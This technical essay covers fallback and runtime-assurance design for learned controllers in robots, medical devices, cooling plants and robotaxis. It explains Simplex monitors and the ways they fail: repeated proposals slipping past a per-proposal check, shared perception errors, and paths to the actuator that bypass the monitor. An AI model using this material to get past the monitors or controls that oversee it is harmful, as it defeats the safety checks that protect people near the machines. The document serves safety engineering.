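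Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, split the work between a large cloud model and a small model on the robot so that a late reply from the cloud does less harm. The cloud model supplies information about the task, and the robot's model combines the latest information it has received with a current camera image. They trained both models on a mixture of current and old images. On a real arm with one second of added network delay, the system completed 8 of 10 tasks with stationary objects and 7 of 10 with moving ones. A comparison system without a current local image completed none.

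The experiment ran only ten trials per condition, and every reply eventually arrived, so it did not test a complete disconnection. The robot uses the latest cloud information however old it is, so if the connection were lost completely, it could continue with a task that no longer makes sense. It would need a separate limit on the information's age, after which it would stop or switch to a simpler program.

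In *VLA Handover*, a smaller model on the robot chooses most of its actions, and the system calls the server only when a monitor predicts failure. Increasing the server delay to one second therefore added less than 1.2 seconds to the average task. On one set of tasks, however, at delays of half a second or more, the system's success rate was 4.3 to 11.0 percentage points lower than with the server model in full control. The lower success rate may be acceptable for a robot that can keep working without a network, but only if the smaller model's mistakes are harmless.

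### Insulin pumps and data-centre cooling

Automated insulin delivery is an everyday example of a preset default. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, describe a pump whose algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and relies on an explicit model rather than a learned controller. If the sensor connection is missing for 20 minutes or longer, the algorithm stops adjusting the dose and the pump returns to the patient's stored profile.

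If an insulin pump loses its command signal, holding the last command would be risky, because it might be a raised dose for a glucose peak that has since passed. Stopping the insulin could lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, a position paper from the Austrian Diabetes Association, says that returning to the pump's stored rate minimizes this risk. But the dose then no longer adjusts to high or low glucose, so the paper recommends that patients check their glucose frequently.

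The stored rate may be wrong. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can expose patients to persistently high or low glucose when the automation stops. In Breton and Kovatchev's data from 9,451 users, the median user had the automation running 94.2 per cent of the time. The algorithm's corrections could therefore hide an error in the stored rate.

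Some automated insulin systems can protect against low glucose even after the command signal is lost. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a trial protocol, describes a system whose control algorithm runs on a smartphone. If the phone is out of range, the pump returns to its programmed doses within 30 minutes. A separate function can still stop the insulin when glucose is low, as long as the sensor is working.

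Google used a local fallback for a learned cooling controller in its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that neural networks in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent back cooling settings. The local control system checked the settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which switched the plant smoothly to conventional on-site rules. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state.

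Gamble and Gao list constant communication with the cloud as a safeguard, but they do not specify how long the connection must be lost before AI control ends. The design is still a useful model for a lost link, because the on-site rules could cool the servers without the cloud. Leaving AI control meant losing only the energy savings, which averaged about 30 per cent at the time.

### When the signal returns

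People may have moved into a machine's path while it was stopped, so a *restart interlock* keeps it stopped after the signal returns until somebody deliberately resets it. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a humanoid robot stands still if it loses communication. After any stop, an operator has to clear the cause and acknowledge the stop on a control panel before work resumes.

The insulin pump, by contrast, resumes automatic control by itself when the sensor reconnects. This is reasonable because the pump has no moving arm that could hit anyone, and requiring a button press could leave a sleeping patient on an unadjusted dose all night.

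Conventional controllers can also restart with the wrong target. LANL's warning about restart settings also covers *set-point tracking*, in which the target follows the measured value while the controller is not controlling the process. If a tank cools from 80 to 50 degrees during an outage, a controller that tracked the temperature may keep the tank at 50, while one that kept the old target may apply full heat at once. The safer behavior depends on what is in the tank.

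Many controllers keep a running total of past errors and increase their output as the total grows. If the total keeps growing while commands aren't reaching a valve, the controller may drive the valve to its limit when the link returns. Engineers prevent this by freezing or resetting the total during the outage.

A learned controller's memory may contain old images, a record of its previous commands and a queue of unfinished movements. If the robot arm resumes from these, it may lower a casting onto a spot where a worker has since placed a tool. *HearthNet* guards against outdated memory by having a restarted agent first load the current state of the home from a shared record. If the agent then sends a command based on an outdated version of that record, the coordinating agent rejects the command and makes the restarted agent synchronize again.

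For the robot arm, the equivalent is to empty the queue, take a new image, read the actual joint positions and compute a new plan before releasing the brakes. The arm should also reject any reply to a request it sent before the outage, because the network may deliver such a reply after the link recovers.

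## When the learned controller keeps sending commands but they are wrong

A watchdog checks only that valid commands keep arriving, so it does not trip if the model in the casting cell misclassifies a worker's grey glove as a casting and steers the gripper towards it.

The model's confidence score does not reliably reveal such errors. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. The arm needs a separate check on where the command would take it to catch the error, and a second controller that can take over.

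### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers devised the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s to test new controllers on running plants without endangering them. It has four parts. The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation. A *fallback controller*, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes a limited but safe action, such as bringing the machine to a controlled stop. A *monitor* checks whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety, and a *switch* connects one of the two controllers to the actuator.

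In each control cycle, the sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and the learned controller outputs a command. The monitor predicts the resulting state and checks whether the fallback could keep the machine within its limits from there. If so, the switch passes the command to the actuator. Otherwise, it discards the command and gives control to the fallback, which keeps control until the machine is well clear of its limits.

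Engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for fighter jets that overrides a pilot rather than a learned controller. A computer compares the flight path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The light curtain in the casting cell also overrides the model, but only by cutting the power, which would not help an aircraft.

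*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that proposes the same structure for machines that use large general-purpose models, including VLAs. Formal proofs don't scale to models that large, so the agenda concentrates them on smaller parts that engineers can specify and check.

### The safe limit, the recoverable set and the trigger

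The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the machine reaches the *safe limit*, the line it must not cross, because the fallback needs room to work. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine inside that limit, so the *trigger threshold*, at which the monitor makes the switch, has to lie inside this set.

As an illustration, imagine a motor that balances a pole. Left alone, the pole's tilt grows by 20 per cent from one control step to the next, and the command adds to the tilt or subtracts from it:

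next tilt = 1.2 × present tilt + command

The fallback can push by at most 1 degree per step in either direction. At a tilt of 1 ÷ (1.2 − 1) = 5 degrees, the pole would fall by another 1 degree in the next step, which the fallback can just cancel. The recoverable set therefore ends at 5 degrees on either side. The fallback can bring the pole back from any smaller tilt, but a larger one keeps growing even at full power.

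Now suppose the safe limit is 8 degrees, where the pole hits a guard. A fallback that takes over at 7 degrees is too late, even with a degree to spare. It pushes back as hard as it can, but the tilt still goes to 7.4, then 7.88, then 8.46 degrees.

A trigger at 5 degrees is also too late, because the learned controller can increase the tilt before the next check. If it can push the pole outward by 0.5 degrees in that time, a tilt of x can become 1.2x + 0.5. To keep this below 5, the trigger must be set below 3.75 degrees, less than half the safe limit.

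The table compares the trigger at 7 with two closer cases. In one, the learned controller's worst push takes the pole from 3.8 degrees to 5.06. In the other, it takes the pole from 3.7 degrees to 4.94.

| Steps after the fallback takes over | Takeover at 7 | Takeover at 5.06 | Takeover at 4.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | 5.07 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 7.88 | 5.09 | 4.91 |
| 3 | 8.46 (over the limit) | 5.10 | 4.90 |
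| 10 | – | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| 20 | – | 7.30 | 2.70 |
| 22 | – | 8.31 (over the limit) | 1.69 |

After a takeover at 5.06, the pole stays within the safe limit for 21 steps. An operator watching the display might well think the fallback was working, although it was bound to fail from the start.

Delays and measurement errors lower the threshold further. If the monitor checks only every second step, the learned controller can send two bad commands between checks, and the threshold falls to about 2.7 degrees. If the sensor may read 0.2 degrees low, the designer has to subtract another 0.2. The monitor can recover some of the lost range by predicting each actual command's effect instead of assuming the worst. At 4.5 degrees, it can accept a command of −0.5, which leads to 4.9, and reject a command of zero, which leads to 5.4.

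### Recoverable sets of real machines

Most machines have too many variables for such a simple calculation. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a commercial laboratory pendulum that stands on the end of a rotating arm, so its state consists of two angles and two speeds. No formula gives its exact recoverable set, so they approximated the set with an ellipsoid that lies inside it. They then computed an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface.

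The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only once the index drops below 0.1. This gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When the experimenters gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards instability. The fallback then steadied it, and the network resumed control.

This monitor checks the pendulum's present state but doesn't predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could therefore carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set between checks, as happens to the pole at 3.8 degrees. They left out prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but they advise other designers to account for it.

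The monitor switches too late if the estimated recoverable set is too large, and unnecessarily if it is too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce unnecessary switching by analyzing several fallback controllers in advance. While the robot is running, the monitor constructs the recoverable set for the robot's current situation and can choose between the fallbacks. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The researchers tested the design on a physical robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

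In Singletary and colleagues' method, a computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state instead of computing the set of recoverable states in advance. The current state counts as recoverable if the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and reaches a condition such as level flight within a fixed time. An inaccurate simulation can therefore misclassify the state.

Their system also replaces the switch with gradual mixing. Far from any limit the pilot has full control, and the backup's share of the command grows as the aircraft gets closer. This avoids an abrupt takeover, but Jäger and colleagues warn that mixtures are hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it. A *safety filter* instead makes the smallest change to the command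 that keeps the machine safe. According to Jäger and colleagues, filters can make the command fluctuate rapidly near a limit, which wears out the actuator.

### Why retries weaken a monitor

Many planners propose another action when the monitor rejects the first, or generate a batch of actions and carry out one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can defeat a monitor that tests each proposal separately.

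If a monitor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe actions and everything the model proposes is unsafe, the risk of carrying out an unsafe action is 5 per cent with one proposal. With ten proposals, if the monitor's errors are independent, it rejects all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the risk is about 40 per cent. With fifty proposals, the risk is about 92 per cent.

These figures depend on how the errors are related. If the monitor makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the risk stays at 5 per cent however many proposals it checks. If no two errors ever occur together, ten proposals raise the risk to 50 per cent. A designer who hasn't studied the errors can't know which figure applies.

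Wan and colleagues address this by certifying a set of actions without relying on the controller's proposals. The monitor uses sensor readings to work out which states the machine might be in, then finds the actions that are safe in all of them. Only these actions can reach the actuator. An unsafe action gets through only if the set mistakenly includes one, and further proposals don't change the set.

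For the balanced pole, suppose the sensor shows the tilt is between 3.9 and 4.1 degrees. A safe command has to keep the pole below 5 degrees even if the true tilt is 4.1. Since 1.2 × 4.1 = 4.92, the monitor accepts commands below 0.08 and rejects the rest. It would reject an outward push of 0.5 no matter how many times the learned controller sent it.

The remaining risk is that the true tilt lies outside the measured range. If the probability of this is 0.1 per cent at each step, adding these probabilities gives an upper bound of 100 per cent after a thousand steps, which guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the state with a method whose error probability covers the whole run.

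Because this safety argument makes no assumptions about the learned model, engineers can retrain or replace the model without redoing it. They lose this advantage if the monitor relies on the model's self-assessment. For example, a rule that skips the check when the model's confidence is high lets through any wrong command issued with high confidence. The paper is a draft with proofs but no experiments, and it assumes the fallback is safe.

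### Results on robots and vehicles

Nesti and colleagues also tested Simplex on a physical rover in a corridor course about 20 metres long. A neural network steered the rover, while a monitor measured the distance to walls and obstacles with a lidar (a laser scanner). As the distance shrank, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

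When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time one scan takes. The rover took longer to come to rest. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without stopping. They don't give a rate of needless stops, but they narrowed the safety zones at the sides because wider zones would have caused many such stops in a corridor two metres across.

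Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a command monitor in a driving simulator. On runs without faults, it rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted. The rate rose with longer predictions but fell to 2 per cent at the longest, so the individual figures are probably noisy.

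In 108 further runs, the planner issued faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions both without a monitor and with a conventional Simplex monitor. The Simplex monitor detected none of the faulty plans because it checked only for dangers such as collisions, and a car that skips a checkpoint may still be driving safely. Tsai and Hariri's monitor also predicts whether the mission can still succeed, and it raised the completion rate to 73 per cent. The planner in these runs followed written rules, but in a smaller trial with a learned controller, the same monitor raised success from 28 to 75 per cent.

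A monitor could also appear to help simply because it makes the machine do less. *WAtcher* (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms by comparing its monitor with one that rejected the same number of movements at random. Hazards occurred in 21.3 per cent of trials without a monitor, 18.8 per cent with random rejection and 6.3 per cent with the real monitor. Task success rose from 86.3 to 88.8 per cent. Each method had only 80 trials, and the monitor was itself a trained model whose reliability would need separate evidence.

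The most demanding physical test is Singletary and colleagues' trial on a modified F-16. The system kept the aircraft within set limits on altitude, location and g-force throughout fourteen scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights show that a backup can take over a fast aircraft smoothly, but a human pilot flew them, so they don't test the errors a learned controller would make.

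### What the scheme depends on

The learned controller must have no path to the actuator that bypasses the monitor. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor, the fallback and the motor connection are in another. The network can send its commands only to the second machine. A diagnostic port that also accepted motor commands from the network would defeat this design, however good the monitor was.

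The fallback also has to work in the machine's current state. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analyzed, the fallback engaged but didn't prevent the failure. Their fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, and 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a similar problem with a robot arm. When two obstacles were close together, the safety filter often had trouble finding a safe movement and could steer the arm away from one obstacle into the other.

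Even a successful intervention can leave the machine in a position from which the learned controller can't continue. The same filter sometimes left the gripper where it could no longer grasp its block. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the model on more varied demonstrations, so that it can resume from the unusual positions a filter leaves it in. Without such training, the arm may drift back towards the same limit and trigger the fallback again.

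Finally, the monitor must not share the sensors, processor or power supply whose failure it has to catch. The rover only partly meets this condition. Its monitor doesn't use the camera, but it checks the same lidar distances that the neural network steers by, so a lidar fault that hides a wall would cause both to miss it.

The rover's two virtual machines also run on one chip. Software called a hypervisor gives each its own processor cores and memory, so a crash or an intrusion in the learned controller's virtual machine should not reach the monitor. But a power failure would stop the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback together. The rover would then do whatever its motors do by default, so Simplex doesn't remove the need for a spring-applied brake.

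Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) make the same point about Simplex in general in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*. They say its contribution to safety depends on what the monitor covers, how fast the system switches to the fallback, what the fallback can do and how independent the parts are. Designers have to analyze common causes of failure separately, because showing the monitor and the controller as two boxes in a diagram doesn't make them independent.

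### When the monitor misses the same obstacle

A learned controller's errors often begin in perception. If a car's neural network fails to detect a stopped lorry, a monitor that takes its list of obstacles from that network will check the command against a list that omits the lorry and accept it, however accurate the monitor's calculations are.

Wan and colleagues prove that better software can't always distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one. Two situations can produce the same sensor data even though driving on is safe in only one of them. A monitor's probability of wrongly allowing the action in the unsafe situation and its probability of wrongly refusing it in the safe one then add up to at least 100 per cent. A monitor that allows the action in only 1 per cent of unsafe cases must therefore refuse it in at least 99 per cent of safe ones. The designer can add a sensor that distinguishes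 the situations, rule out the dangerous one in advance, or permit only actions that are safe in both.

*Perception Simplex* addresses the problem by giving the monitor its own obstacle detector. This detector groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no learned model (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026, *Synergistic Simplex*). Engineers can therefore work out which obstacles it is certain to find. At distance x, these are obstacles at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. From this they calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the detector finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed, the car brakes to a full stop.

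The geometric detector has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for harmless objects beside its path. Bansal and colleagues' *Synergistic Simplex* lets the monitor use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away.

Bansal and colleagues say safety standards normally keep unverified learned outputs out of the safety layer, but they argue that lane detection is an acceptable exception because it neither feeds the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. A missed obstacle therefore can't corrupt the lane estimate. They prohibit the monitor from using anything that the network's obstacle detection relies on, because one error in anything they shared could disable both detectors.

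They tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs per setting. To imitate the neural network failing to detect an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the lane | Routes completed past a harmless obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
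| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision but stopped needlessly in nine of ten runs past the harmless obstacle. Synergistic Simplex stopped in three. Bansal and colleagues attribute those stops to lane estimates that placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. Neither system got past the obstacle that was actually in the lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the safety layer instead gave the planner the obstacle's position so the car could change lanes early. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

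Using the lane estimate in the monitor adds risk if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose lane errors cause an accident half the time and mislead the monitor half the time, and uncorrected missed obstacles cause an accident half the time. If both detections fail, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an accident probability of 75 per cent for the neural network alone, 50 per cent for Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent for Synergistic Simplex.

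It is therefore important how often both fail together, and the definition of independence doesn't determine that. Two outputs count as independent if neither feeds the other, even when they come from the same camera and lidar. In the tested system, they also come from the same neural network. Fog or an unusual road surface could make both wrong at once. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from the guarantee, and in their tests they assume that lane detection is correct and no sensor fails.

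The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues suggest the guarantee is enough for motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic.

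## Machines that are not safe when switched off

Some machines can't reach a safe state by switching off, or even by stopping where they are. If the safety layer of a self-driving car brakes to a full stop on a motorway, a lorry may still hit the car from behind. A person or a system has to keep controlling such machines until they reach a safe state.

The time a machine needs to reach a safe state varies. A walking robot needs a second or two to plant both feet and steady itself. A car in moving traffic needs several seconds to reach the edge of the road, and an aircraft may have to fly for an hour to reach a runway. A nuclear reactor needs cooling for days or longer, because its fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat output just after the control rods go in and end the chain reaction, and that heat falls slowly. At Fukushima Daiichi the rods worked as intended, but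 the reactors had no safe default for the remaining heat, and the accident followed from the loss of cooling.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power. The table applies them to the arm in the casting cell and to a two-legged robot.

| Stop category | What happens | Robot arm with brakes | Walking robot |
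|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | The brakes clamp and the arm stops abruptly | The robot falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The arm slows smoothly, then the brakes clamp | The robot has to sit or kneel before the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The motors hold the arm still | The robot stands and keeps balancing |

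On the arm, a category 0 stop backs up the other two. In a category 1 stop, a timer can cut the motor supply after half a second even if the controller hasn't responded to the command to slow down. In a category 2 stop, a monitor can cut the supply if the arm drifts from its resting position. The brakes clamp in both cases. On the walking robot, the same timer would drop a robot that hadn't finished sitting down, and the same monitor would turn a stumble into a fall, so there is no simpler stop to use if the balancing program fails.

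Ding and colleagues compare their humanoid cell with a standard Siemens emergency-stop circuit, in which two monitored contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. Together, the contactors fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. The humanoid cell instead uses a wireless message and the robot's balancing program, and nobody has established a failure rate for that program. Engineers can still rate the light curtain and the safety controller by the usual methods, but the part of the system from the robot's receipt of the stop command onward is unrated.

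Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the robot's halt to a category 1 stop. Unless something later seats the robot and cuts the power, category 2 seems to fit better, because the robot needs its motors to stay upright. The category matters because an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

### Why a humanoid falls

A standing humanoid robot carries its weight high above two small feet, and motors in its ankles, knees and hips continually correct its balance. If the motors lose power, the knees fold and the robot collapses.

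A designer could fit a spring-applied brake to every joint, as on the arm. The joints would then lock, which works if the robot is standing still with its weight over its feet. In the middle of a step, the locked robot would topple. If it is modelled as a single mass 0.7 metres above the edge of its foot, starting from rest 2 degrees past the tipping point, it leans about 7 degrees after half a second and about 40 degrees after a full second. A robot that is already moving forward falls sooner.

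Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a humanoid's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. He concludes that humanoids should slow down or change route more often instead of stopping, and that fences and light curtains are impractical for robots meant to move through a whole facility. The physics supports a controlled stop, but it doesn't show that a robot can manage with fewer stops, because a person who steps in front of the robot still needs it to halt.

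Even a controlled stop can knock the robot over if it is too abrupt. Ding and colleagues say that a robot standing on one foot generally has to complete its step before it can hold still, so the stopping time depends on where in its stride the command arrives. They measured 0.3 to 1 second for the stopping movement itself. They also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

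A long stopping time also takes up floor space. The standard rule for placing a light curtain is

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through

where the approach speed of a walking person is 1.6 metres per second. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.76 metres before the allowance. Their whole workspace measures 3 metres by 1.5. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so they limit its speed and where it can go. The 1.1 seconds appear to assume a normal wireless delay. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 metres.

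### When the robot can still stop

Like the pole on a motor, a humanoid has a recoverable set. For the humanoid, these are the states from which a controlled stop will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognize these states for one task, in which a Unitree G1 robot takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down.

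The researchers' fallback controller brings the robot to a stand with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position. To find out which states it can safely start from, they recorded the robot's states during the task, copied each one into a simulator and started the fallback there. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled the state unsafe. They took extra samples from the parts of the task where the network made the most mistakes, which reduced the number of simulations needed for similar accuracy by about 40 per cent.

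Stopping was riskier while the robot was picking up or putting down the object than while it was walking. Most failed stops happened while the legs were still, when the arms hit something as they moved to the set position. The fallback could balance the robot but had no information about the conveyor beside it. Unlike a brake, a controlled stop therefore needs some information about the surroundings.

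The network correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones in recordings of the real robot that it had not been trained on. A monitor that acted on every warning would therefore interrupt the robot in 30 per cent of the states from which it could have stopped safely. The simulator supplied the correct answers even for these recordings, so the figures don't measure how often the physical robot would have fallen. In simulations with unusually high floor friction, the robot tended to tip over its own feet when it braked, and the share of unsafe states that the network recognized dropped from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent.

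Sun and colleagues are too generous in saying that detection above 99 per cent meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, the second of the four reliability levels in IEC 61508. They reached 99.4 per cent only in simulation, at a setting that rejected 38 per cent of the safe states. A SIL rating also covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the stop itself.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

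Existing standards don't cover these machines well. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, the rules for industrial robots don't deal with the risks of moving around, and the rules for service robots don't apply in factories.

The International Organization for Standardization's new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Because the definition depends on what happens when the power is cut, it includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels as well as humanoids. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots that a person steers throughout, robots that people ride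 or wear, or road vehicles. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs.

The text was still a working draft in June 2025. A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation, several stages short of publication. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that falls after a loss of power are among the new hazards the standard has to address. Until it is published, a factory that uses humanoids has to build its safety case from standards written for other machines. A humanoid in a home would come under the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, whose revision is at the final draft stage.

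### A power reserve for sitting down

If the main battery fails, a humanoid robot needs energy stored elsewhere to make a controlled stop. Suppose that sitting down takes 2 seconds and that the motors, computer and sensors together draw 300 watts. The robot then needs 300 × 2 = 600 joules of stored energy.

A capacitor can supply this, but its voltage falls as it discharges, and the motor electronics stop working below some minimum. If the capacitor starts at 48 volts and the electronics need at least 36, the usable energy is

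½ × C × (48² − 36²) = 504 × C joules

where C is the capacitance in farads. Setting this equal to 600 gives about 1.2 farads. More than half of the stored energy stays in the capacitor, because the electronics switch off before they can use it.

A real design needs a larger capacitor. If the robot is walking when the battery fails, it may first need an extra second to stop. Running for a total of three seconds at 300 watts takes 900 joules, which requires about 1.8 farads. Capacitors also degrade with age, so one that will lose a fifth of its capacity before replacement should start at about 2.2 farads.

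Peak power can be a tighter limit than energy. If the knees briefly need 900 watts when the capacitor is down to 38 volts, the capacitor has to deliver about 24 amps. With an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms, its output drops by 2.4 volts, which takes it below the electronics' minimum, and they cut out with the robot halfway to the floor. The capacitor also needs a diode or switch to keep its charge from flowing into a short-circuited battery.

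The reserve is an energize-to-trip design, so a capacitor that has lost its charge or capacity causes no trouble until the battery fails. The robot should therefore test the capacitor regularly and not walk if the capacitor fails the test.

### The minimal risk condition of a car

The fallback for an automated car ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible. J3016 also states that safety is outside its scope.

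When something goes wrong, a car can stop in its lane, pull over or finish its trip. Stopping in lane takes the least time and equipment, but the car then obstructs traffic. Pulling over clears the lane but requires more driving with the problem unresolved. Finishing the trip, perhaps at lower speed, spares the passengers from getting out beside a busy road. It is degraded operation rather than a minimal risk condition, because the car hasn't stopped.

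The safest response for an AI-controlled car depends on the fault and the road. A car with a failed air conditioner can finish its trip. If it has lost its side cameras, changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder may be riskier than stopping in its lane. A stationary car is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street where traffic moves at 30 km/h, but on a motorway at night it could cause a fatal crash.

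### Waymo cars with empty batteries

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge stopped traffic in northern San Francisco, trapping Waymo robotaxis. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* counts around a dozen affected cars, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens. Both report that only some ran out of battery power. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove cars, which took hours according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Nobody reported an injury.

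An electric car without drive power can't pull over or finish its trip. This made little difference while traffic was at a standstill, but when the vehicles ahead moved off, the disabled cars stayed where they were. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes one disabled Waymo that held up a line of other robotaxis, which waited behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers took a while to realize that the line wasn't moving, then overtook the cars one by one. Waymo attributed the disruption to "extreme traffic congestion".

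The stranded cars were stable and stopped, so they arguably met the definition of a minimal risk condition, but they could not select where to stop. They also could not move aside for an ambulance.

A car can keep a reserve for its last manoeuvre, as the humanoid can for sitting down, but the distance left to drive is a poor guide to how large that reserve must be. Suppose the nearest suitable parking place is 2 kilometres away, driving takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, and the computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts while the car stands still. The drive needs 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which the stationary car uses up in eight minutes. If the car may have to queue for two hours on the way, it needs 6.4 kilowatt-hours. It should leave for the parking place while it still has enough charge for the queue, or avoid the area when a large event is about to end. If it gets stuck,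 it can make the reserve last longer by switching off whatever it doesn't need.

This problem built up slowly and showed on a gauge. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, by contrast, the problem came from outside the cars.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a person during the manoeuvre that brought it to a minimal risk condition. Koopman reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

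A pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi began to brake just before impact and struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h). One of its front wheels ran over her, and she was under the car when it stopped, 1.78 seconds after the impact.

A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise's summary of the investigation gives the same distance. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, and its software treated the slip as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

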